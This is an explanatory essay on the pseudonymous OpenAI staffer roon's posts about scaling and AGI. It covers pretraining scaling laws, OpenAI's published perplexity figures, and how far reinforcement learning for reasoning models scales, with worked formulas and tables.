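# Roon on scaling, reasoning models and reinforcement learning

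## Who roon is and the technical ideas behind the posts

Roon is the pseudonym of a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Under the handle @tszzl on X, roon writes about how AI systems improve and how soon they might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of this writing is in posts a few sentences long, but some pieces are longer. *Text Is the Universal Interface* (Roon, 2022), a guest essay for the data company Scale, discussed language models and the future of computing nearly three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two and a half years later, Recto (2025) argued with it in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*. Roon also keeps a blog, which Ted Xiao recommends to readers of his newsletter. Its tagline is "gonzo journalism in the age of AGI". Gonzo journalism is reporting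 by someone who is part of the story, which describes roon's position fairly well.

People who disagree with roon still read him closely. One of them is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under the name thezvi and wants governments and companies to keep the option of slowing AI down. In *Read the Roon*, from March 2024, he called roon a worthy opponent but described his arguments for pressing ahead as "some good, some bad and many absurd". In the same exchange, Connor Leahy, a much harsher critic who started the AI company Conjecture, estimated roon's audience at hundreds of thousands of people.

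### Reading the posts as evidence

In the post behind that exchange, roon wrote, "Pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi imo." This is a strong technical claim but a vague one, with no date, definition of AGI or measurement. It could mean that the methods of early 2024 would be enough if companies ran them on more computers. It could also mean that researchers would find any missing methods if they carried on as they were. Many people would accept the second reading but reject the first.

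The forecast was an aside in a post telling readers not to lose sleep over timelines they could not affect, and roon complained afterwards that critics had missed this. It therefore deserves less weight than a forecast its author set out to defend. The critics mostly argued about whether people could still stop AGI. The campaign group PauseAI replied that building it takes hordes of highly paid engineers and an intact supply chain for very complex hardware. That may well be right, but it is compatible with roon's technical claim, because a project can need enormous resources without needing new ideas.

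Small changes in wording matter a lot in texts this short. Roon had added that he, half his colleagues and "Sama" (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive) could drop dead and AGI would still happen. A reader of thezvi objected that the newsletter had quoted the line without the word "half", which the text now includes. The reader pointed out that leaving out "half" suggests some other company would build AGI instead. Roon seems to mean that OpenAI is close enough to AGI for the surviving colleagues to finish the job.

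Many of the posts survive only because somebody else copied them. Roon deletes posts when, as he puts it, "miscommunication risk is high", and he considers people who take screenshots antisocial. He also jokes that readers assume his vague posts are about AGI when they are about love. It is therefore best to cite a post with its date and the page that reproduces it, and to read the surrounding posts before deciding that it was serious.

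Roon has cited his job as a reason to believe him, saying that the claim about AGI should be "all the more clarifying" from someone at OpenAI. His job does give the claim some weight, because staff at a leading lab see experiments, including failed ones, long before the public does. But roon also says he would never post secrets, so readers get the conclusion without the data that might support it. He also has a stake in forecasting steady progress, because OpenAI raises money and hires people on the expectation that its models will keep getting better. Roon has written that he took worries about deployments to OpenAI's leadership on several occasions and was wrong to worry each time. The remark is evidence of real access, but it is also one employee's favourable verdict on his own employer, and outsiders cannot check it.

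So the posts are decent evidence of what a well-placed person believes. Readers need measurements to check whether those beliefs are true, and a few technical ideas to understand the measurements.

### Pretraining and the scaling law

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large collection of text through the network. At every point in the text, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) by assigning a probability to each possible token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

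Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average it over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At one half, the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which makes it easier to interpret. These two models have perplexities of 4 and 2, which correspond to a choice among four or two equally likely tokens. To make the test fair, researchers compute the loss on text that is similar to the training data but was not used in training.

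Compute is the amount of calculation spent, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of the sort computer chips do). Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the standard estimate for pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes about 2N operations and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N, which gives the factor of six. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

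A scaling law is a fitted curve that connects compute to error. In its simplest form:

L(C) = a·C^(−b)

L is the error that training can still remove, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. L leaves out some error because no model can predict text perfectly. A sentence that starts "My sister's name is" can go on in many ways, and no amount of training will settle which. (Early studies fitted the same kind of curve to the whole loss, including this unavoidable part.) To find the constants, researchers train a family of models of different sizes, record the compute and loss of each, and take logarithms of both. The equation then becomes log L = log a − b·log C, a straight line with slope −b, which is easy to fit.

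This was exciting because the trend held over such a wide range. In the early work that Wolfe describes, researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased a hundred-million-fold. Loss fell in the same regular way with model size and the amount of data, as long as neither of the other two factors was limiting performance. A company could therefore run cheap experiments, extend the trend line, and have a good idea of what an expensive model would achieve before paying for it.

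The slope is where the trouble lies. Suppose that b = 0.05. This value is only for illustration, since real exponents depend on the data, the model and the way researchers do the fit. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left, and so on:

| Compute, relative to the first model | Removable error left | Cut from the last tenfold step |
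|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 8.6 points |

If the first model cost $10 million to train, the one in the last row would cost $10 billion at the same price per operation, and more than two thirds of the removable error would remain. Halving that error would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The result is very sensitive to the exponent, and with b = 0.1 about a thousand times the compute would be enough. With any exponent of this kind, though, steady progress requires multiplying the spending at each step.

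Optimists and pessimists about scaling can both find support in the same line, which has stayed straight over an enormous range but is expensive to follow. The line alone can't settle their disagreement because it predicts errors on text, not the ability to debug a program or prove a theorem. An 11% cut in loss might matter a great deal for such a task or hardly at all.

### Efficiency gains

Spending more is not the only way to lower the error. An efficiency gain is a better method that reaches the same capability with less compute or data, so that a tenfold gain means needing a tenth as much. In the formula, a method that is g times as efficient in its use of compute works as if the developer had g times the compute:

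L = a·(g·C)^(−b)

With the illustrative exponent, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts the removable error by 11%, the same as a tenfold increase in the computing budget, but without using more computing. The two gains multiply, so a developer who uses ten times as much computing and a method ten times as efficient cuts the error by about 21%. That matches the third row of the table but uses only as much computing as the second.

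A well-known example is Chinchilla, a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between the size of the model and the amount of text. Since C = 6 × N × D, a developer can halve the model and double the text using the same compute. Early scaling work had favoured training large models on relatively little text, and usually stopping before they had learned all they could from it. The Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 models with different splits and, as Wolfe recounts, concluded that this advice had left most language models undertrained. They found that model and data should grow in proportion, so with a hundred times the compute, a developer should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Developers who followed the new rule got a lower loss from the same compute.

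Gains of this kind are harder to forecast than gains from spending, because a company can't plan to discover a tenfold better method the way it can plan to buy ten times the compute. They are also harder to see from outside, because labs often keep their best methods secret. Somebody in roon's position might therefore know something about them that the public does not.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

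Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and a growing part of it is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text, but RL can work without an example answer to copy, as long as there is some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests.

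Wolfe describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the most common method in published work on reasoning models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If a model makes four attempts at a maths problem and gets one right, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct one more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

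If all four attempts are right, each one equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all four are wrong. Useful problems are therefore the ones the model solves some of the time, and it needs harder ones as it improves. DAPO, a later variant, drops the problems that the model always solves and keeps drawing new ones until it has a full batch. The method also assigns credit crudely. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so a muddled step in a correct solution is reinforced along with the good ones.

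Researchers also plot RL results against compute and call the curves scaling laws. But Wolfe cautions that these are messier than pretraining scaling laws, and that both the form of the curve and what it measures depend on the particular set-up. When a post on X mentions "scaling", it helps to work out which kind the author means.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, are language models that developers have trained by RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This increases inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. Each token takes roughly 2N operations, the prediction part of the earlier sum, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion operations per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about forty times as much. Unlike training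 compute, which is spent once, inference compute is spent again on every question. The developer can use the extra compute only on questions that need it, without training a new model.

Three disputes about these ideas recur in roon's technical commentary. The first is whether more compute and general methods are enough to reach AGI, or whether an essential idea is still missing. The second is what reasoning models changed, and in particular whether RL can keep delivering improvements beyond tasks where a computer can check the answer. The third is how much improvement is left in deep learning, the family of methods behind all these systems. This includes whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, could make efficiency gains come much faster.

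## Roon's case for scale and general methods

Roon set out his case for scale most fully in *Text Is the Universal Interface*, his 2022 essay for Scale AI. Most of the essay is about building software on language models. The argument about scale takes up only a few paragraphs, but the rest of the essay depends on it.

### From clean data to one general model

Roon writes that researchers used to obsess over cleaning their datasets because they thought bad examples would upset a fragile learning process. Then many realised that "data scale trumps most other priorities", and that it was better to use general methods whose models could grow with the complexity of the data. By 2022 they were training their models on huge amounts of barely filtered text from the internet.

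Models trained this way picked up skills that nobody set out to teach them. Web pages include records of chess games in standard notation, so a model that learns to predict web text also learns to play chess. In another of roon's examples, researchers wrote out a robot's possible moves as text and used a language model to judge them. It put finding a sponge before washing the dishes. If one model can do such different jobs, roon reasons, many other problems might be solvable once somebody writes them out as text.

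Unix is an operating system from around 1970 whose designers favoured small programs that each did one job and passed plain text to one another. Roon thinks a prompt turns a general model into a small program of this kind, with text as its input and output. One prompt can summarise a set of notes, and a second can sort the summaries by relevance to a search. Mem.ai, the note-taking company in the essay, therefore didn't need to collect its own data and train a model. It could rent GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, which had already been trained on half a trillion tokens.

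Roon admits that the models of 2022 made plenty of discouraging errors, so his argument depends on models continuing to improve. He relies on scaling laws, which he calls "inexorable", and writes that language models get smarter "like clockwork" as researchers enlarge both the model and the dataset. He compares the sceptics to people who bet against Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy at first predicted orbits less well than the elaborate earth-centred system. That comparison proves little, since many new theories that start out less accurate than their rivals are wrong. His forecast that prompting would soon look like "a simple dialogue with the machine" was much better, and ChatGPT soon confirmed it.

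The claim about data also holds up fairly well, with one large qualification. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the improvement in data over those years raised efficiency 12-fold, and the improvement in models raised it 3.7-fold. Data therefore mattered more than model design, but the newer datasets were better partly because people had found better ways to select and filter text, which is close to the work that roon described researchers leaving behind. The experiment also used less than a tenth of the compute in the one-billion-parameter example above, and the proportions may be different for the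 largest models.

### Two meanings of "text"

Recto objects that roon uses "text" for two different things. One is a data format, a sequence of characters that people can read and any program can process. The other is free-form natural language. Unix tools use text only in the first sense. The command that lists a folder's files prints readable names, but nobody can ask it in ordinary English for "the report I was working on before the holidays". Language models accept almost any request, which makes them useful, but users can't easily predict what they will do or tell which requests they will get wrong. Recto borrows a complaint from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that such tools free people from having to be precise by offering an interface "too fuzzy to be precise in".

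This seriously weakens the Unix analogy. A pipe between two programs works because each program does the same thing every time, which a chain of prompts doesn't guarantee. Recto adds that using a single model for every job breaks the Unix rule that a program should do one thing well.

It weakens the claim about scale much less, because there text matters in a third way, as training material. A model can learn both from text in the narrow sense, such as chess records and computer code, and from text in the broad sense, such as essays and arguments. How precisely people can instruct the model does not affect whether its error falls as it grows.

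In a footnote, Recto doubts the scaling claim on other grounds. For decades, engineers could shrink the transistors on a chip and run them faster without the chip overheating, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Programs sped up whenever people bought new hardware. When the pattern broke down, programmers had to restructure their software to do several things at once to get the full benefit of a new chip. Recto suspects that AI is still in its "free lunch" period and that something similar may end it, though he accepts that scaling laws were holding in March 2025 and declines to say when they might fail. The analogy gives no reason to expect a breakdown at any particular point, but it is still useful because chips kept improving after Dennard scaling ended, even though users no longer benefited automatically. Loss could likewise keep falling while each further reduction became harder to turn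 into useful abilities.

### The bitter lesson and its author

Roon's history of data closely follows an older argument by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on human expertise. In chess, for example, researchers spent years trying to encode what strong players understand, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive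 search.

In roon's version, the carefully cleaned dataset takes the place of the chess expertise. His argument also requires more data, whereas Sutton's is about computation. Computation has been getting cheaper for decades, but the amount of text people have written is limited.

Sutton's lesson also compares methods. It implies that a method that can use more computation will beat one that can't, but not that the better method will reach general intelligence. Roon made that further claim in early 2024, posting that almost nothing needed to change course to reach AGI.

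Sutton has not reached the same conclusion as Roon. In October 2026 he said that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that agents must keep learning from experience. The strongest case for this view starts from his own "bitter lesson". Pretraining is a general method, but it learns from a record of what people already know, so a language model can be seen as human knowledge built in on a very large scale. A system that acts and learns from the results produces new data for as long as it runs, and more computation gives it more to learn from. People also keep learning all their lives, whereas a standard language model's parameters are fixed once its developers release it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is lost to the next unless somebody stores it or trains the model again.

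Roon's side has a reasonable answer to part of this. Knowledge from text may be what makes learning from experience practical, since a model that already understands a problem will find good solutions far more often than one that starts from nothing. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Models built this way have also produced new mathematics, so human text has not confined them to what people already knew. However, none of this lets a model keep learning after release, so Sutton's objection stands on that point. Nobody has a scale for measuring the figure of a quarter, so it is best read as a statement that most of the work remains.

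### What OpenAI's perplexity figures measured

Until late 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence on whether pretraining at the leading labs was still improving. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record. He thinks modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the one simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

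They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI tested each base model (the model as it is after pretraining) on the same held-out sample of the company's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. The published number is log-perplexity, another name for the cross-entropy loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by the news site overfeed.news, gives the main values. The last two columns below convert them into perplexity and the probability that a model would have to give every correct token to get the same loss.

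| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Loss fell very unevenly. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Even the first figure overstates progress in the earlier period. Three years at that rate comes to less than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. The exception was GPT-4.5,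 a larger model, which did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

So "like clockwork" was wrong about OpenAI's pretraining for most of the period since roon wrote it, but he was right about the larger matter, because the plateau ended. Gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for both the plateau and the later gains. OpenAI may have tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity it had not yet been able to exploit. Gw does not claim to know that this is true, but it fits a public remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together.

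If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is largely catching up and shouldn't be extrapolated far into the future. Spread over the three and a half years or so after GPT-4, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. The history would also show how much a scaling law depends on the people following it. Roon's essay credited the clockwork to researchers and engineers "concentrated in a few Silicon Valley companies". Simeon, a critic whose reply to Roon's 2024 post was collected by thezvi, put the number of irreplaceable people at the forefront below 200.

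Some of the curve's shape could come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve may be an artefact, though thezvi doubts this. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens can raise it even if the model is no worse. For example, if a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 on each. If a new tokenizer joins them into one, the same prediction has a probability of one quarter and a loss of 1.39. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, longer tokens could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, which would explain part of the plateau but not the later drop.

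The best reason to believe in the general direction is that a second company, Anthropic, has also reported it. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* twelve days after Pachocki's post, and it also shows loss falling over time.

Neither the falling loss nor the 2026 acceleration shows that scale was the cause. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka says he would still like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the formula from the previous section is applied to the whole loss with the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.1, it would take about six times. Either multiple could come from more actual compute, better methods or both. A different mix of training data could also help, since the test consists entirely of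 code and a model trained on more code should do better on it.

### From lower loss to general intelligence

Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss can't be used to predict which abilities will appear at which value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 names no specific ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

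Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the measure misses whatever a model gains by thinking before it answers. That gain is large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If roon's 2024 post saying "nothing needs to change course" meant that larger pretraining runs would be enough, the next two years counted against it, because most of OpenAI's progress came from elsewhere. If the course already included reinforcement learning, the post is still defensible, but its claim about scale is much less specific.

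The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when pretraining loss began to fall much faster but broad measures of ability did not speed up to match. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model may not gain as much from a long answer. Techkoll described the note in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports. Still, Recto's chip analogy would lead one to look for this sort of gap, in which the underlying technology improves faster than the results.

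OpenAI's loss measurements don't test Sutton's objection, because OpenAI computed each loss on a finished model with fixed parameters and a fixed sample of code. A model could score extremely well on that test and still be unable to learn anything lasting from its first day of use.

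## Reasoning models and how far reinforcement learning scales

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so the large gap between them came mostly from what OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI has kept its full training method secret, but the outline is well known. Nat McAleese of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *o3, Oh My*, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said o3 came from scaling up that training.

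### How labs train a reasoning model

When a lab uses RL to train a reasoning model, each attempt at a problem is a chain of thought followed by a final answer, and a program checks only the answer. A correct answer reinforces all the reasoning that led to it, so nobody has to write out ideal reasoning or mark individual steps. If checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working tends to lead to correct answers, the model learns to do so more often.

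Long chains of thought take a lot of compute, so labs usually limit them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gave its model about 12,000 tokens to think in most experiments. If the model ran over, the researchers inserted a sentence telling it that time was up and to give its answer.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American maths exam for school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for RL in one graph and with the compute used for answering in the other. A lab could therefore improve a model without a bigger pretraining run, and get still better answers by letting it think longer.

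### Roon on o1 and o3

On 18 June 2026, roon posted that it was "crazy" that OpenAI had described these principles publicly in the middle of a race. People replied that the parts were already public. STaR, a method from 2022, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer. DeepSeekMath, a paper by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced GRPO in early 2024. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned through RL to write proofs that a computer could check. Another reply was that DeepSeek had followed o1 within about two months.

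The replies are right that the ideas weren't new. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training, also says that researchers had explored the key ones before o1. But it adds that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024. A lab that tried it earlier could easily have got poor results and given up. OpenAI's announcement was valuable as evidence that the method now worked and kept improving with more compute, which would help any competitor decide where to spend its money. This is the best argument for roon's view. DeepSeek's speed is consistent with it, but DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 and may already have been working towards a reasoning model.

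When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Roon posted mostly about its results. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. Running that version of o3 cost more than $1,000 on some tasks. It then came out that OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, said that this raised serious questions. Roon made fun of the complaint ("it's all over now"), but he also answered that other benchmarks showed "improvements in reasoning across the board". This was fair, since the 200 to 300 practice puzzles could hardly explain o3's results in maths and programming.

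Roon also agreed with an analysis by Mike Bober-Irizar, writing that "arc is hard due to perception rather than reasoning". Bober-Irizar had found that language models do much worse on larger grids, although people don't. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. Earlier models may therefore have been able to reason about puzzles that they failed because they couldn't read the grids properly. The finding also makes o3's ARC score weaker evidence that RL had improved reasoning, because some of the jump may have come from reading the grids better.

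In another reply, roon said that o3's real performance on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the test, was "much higher" than the 30% a critic had quoted. François Chollet, who created the tests, and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. That result doesn't support roon's claim, though it doesn't quite refute it if he meant a model that had been trained on the new puzzles.

In his most sweeping post at the time, he wrote that "nobody should give or receive any career advice right now" because everyone was underestimating how much would change. He did not tie this to RL in particular.

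In January 2025 Gwern, an independent writer on AI, named roon among several OpenAI people who had suddenly become more hopeful, and suggested a reason. In Gwern's account, a model like o1 is mainly useful for producing training data for the next one. Whenever o1 finds a correct answer after a long search, OpenAI can cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean version. The new model then starts with better intuitions and can search further. Staff who had watched scores climb through several rounds of this might well expect them to keep climbing. Gwern was guessing at what OpenAI staff believed, and allowed that the method might be a one-time boost. Another commenter thought roon sounded no more excited than usual.

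### What ten times the compute buys

OpenAI (2025) reported that RL for o3 showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor of ten, and performance was still improving. This supports the optimists, but further scaling could become too expensive even if the trend continues.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's graphs to estimate how much compute RL needs to raise a model's score. On the o1 graphs, 100 times the inference compute took the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later graph covering o1 and o3 is fairly consistent with this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over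 a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. At half the slope, ten times the RL compute improves the score about as much as letting the model think for three times as long.

That was still well worth doing at first, because labs were using so little compute for RL. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes total training compute, counting pretraining as 1.

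| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row gives roughly the same improvement, but the first raises the cost by 9% and the last multiplies it by more than nine. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. That November, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from cheap RL, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

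Rising costs offer some support for this. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming too resource-intensive for many researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

The 10,000-fold figure is uncertain, though, because the training curves come from one company and one kind of maths exam, and Ord had to read the slopes off published charts. His comparisons of o3 with o1 and GPT-5 on other tests fit the rule, but for GPT-5 he had to assume how much RL OpenAI had used. More importantly, the rule describes spending more on roughly the same method, and efficiency gains could bring the same improvement at lower cost.

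### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line can't describe a percentage score for ever, because the score can't pass 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to their RL runs, in a study that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPU-hours):

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems the model gets right after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

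Suppose that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has B = 1. At ten times the midpoint compute, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The model has made 91% of its possible gain of 40 points, which puts it at about 56%. Another tenfold increase would add only about three more points. A steeper curve runs out sooner:

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 2 |
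|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.99% |

The middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so Ord's lines are compatible with this curve. Ord presumes that OpenAI's graphs show the middle of an S-curve.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed the forecast closely. They also found that some methods that looked better early in training leveled off at lower performance. Similar to pretraining scaling laws, the curve gives advance warning that could save a lab from spending heavily on a method that is about to level off.

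The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so its ceiling isn't a limit on RL in general. In these experiments, more compute meant going over the same set of about 53,000 maths problems again. The ceiling also moved when the researchers changed the set-up. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, well outside the margin of error of about two points. Larger batches of problems and room for longer answers also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A bigger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A lab that gets close to one ceiling can therefore look for a higher one, but the formula doesn't predict whether the lab will find it or how much the search will cost.

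### What RL inherits from pretraining

The bigger model's success suggests that RL works better on a better starting point. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control every stage cheaply. They pretrained small models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a joint scaling law:

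R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here R is the share of puzzles solved on the first try, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term is the score a model should reach at C_ref, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term gives the improvement from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. That improvement was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data and, to a lesser extent, for bigger models.

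Pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes additional RL more productive. The best share of compute to give RL still grew with total compute, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in the comparison. The law holds only locally, because it has no ceiling and fails once a model has nearly mastered the test. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, with at most 680 million parameters in the RL runs. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern on maths problems, which makes the result more likely to carry over.

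Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This may be why RL raised first-try scores much more reliably than the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, which stayed almost flat for the larger models. The claim that RL only brings out what is already there is partly right, but getting a model to regularly play a correct move it would hardly ever have played before is a real gain in ability for anyone using it.

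Practitioners have given similar explanations for why RL has done better than they expected. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who work on model training at other companies. According to a Chinese news summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge gave much of the credit to a stage between pretraining and RL in which labs train on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He estimated that this stage takes a model 80% of the way to its final state. O'Neill suggested that a model can go quite abruptly from solving a task 0.5% of the time to 90% of the time, and that progress looks smooth only because labs average over many tasks.

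RL may tell a model only whether a long answer was right or wrong. Millidge's other explanation is that this signal is valuable because it concerns what matters, whereas a model copying written solutions also has to learn many irrelevant details of wording. Ord considers the same signal severely inefficient, because RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. Both can be right if RL is a slow way to acquire knowledge but a good way to learn to use it, which fits the chess results.

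### Beyond checkable answers

Much of roon's optimism depends on whether these gains extend beyond maths and code. When o3 was announced, Marcus argued that o1 was not a general-purpose reasoner and worked only where there was plenty of suitable training data. Thezvi, responding to a similar claim in the *New York Times*, said that the method works best in such areas but that this doesn't mean it works only there.

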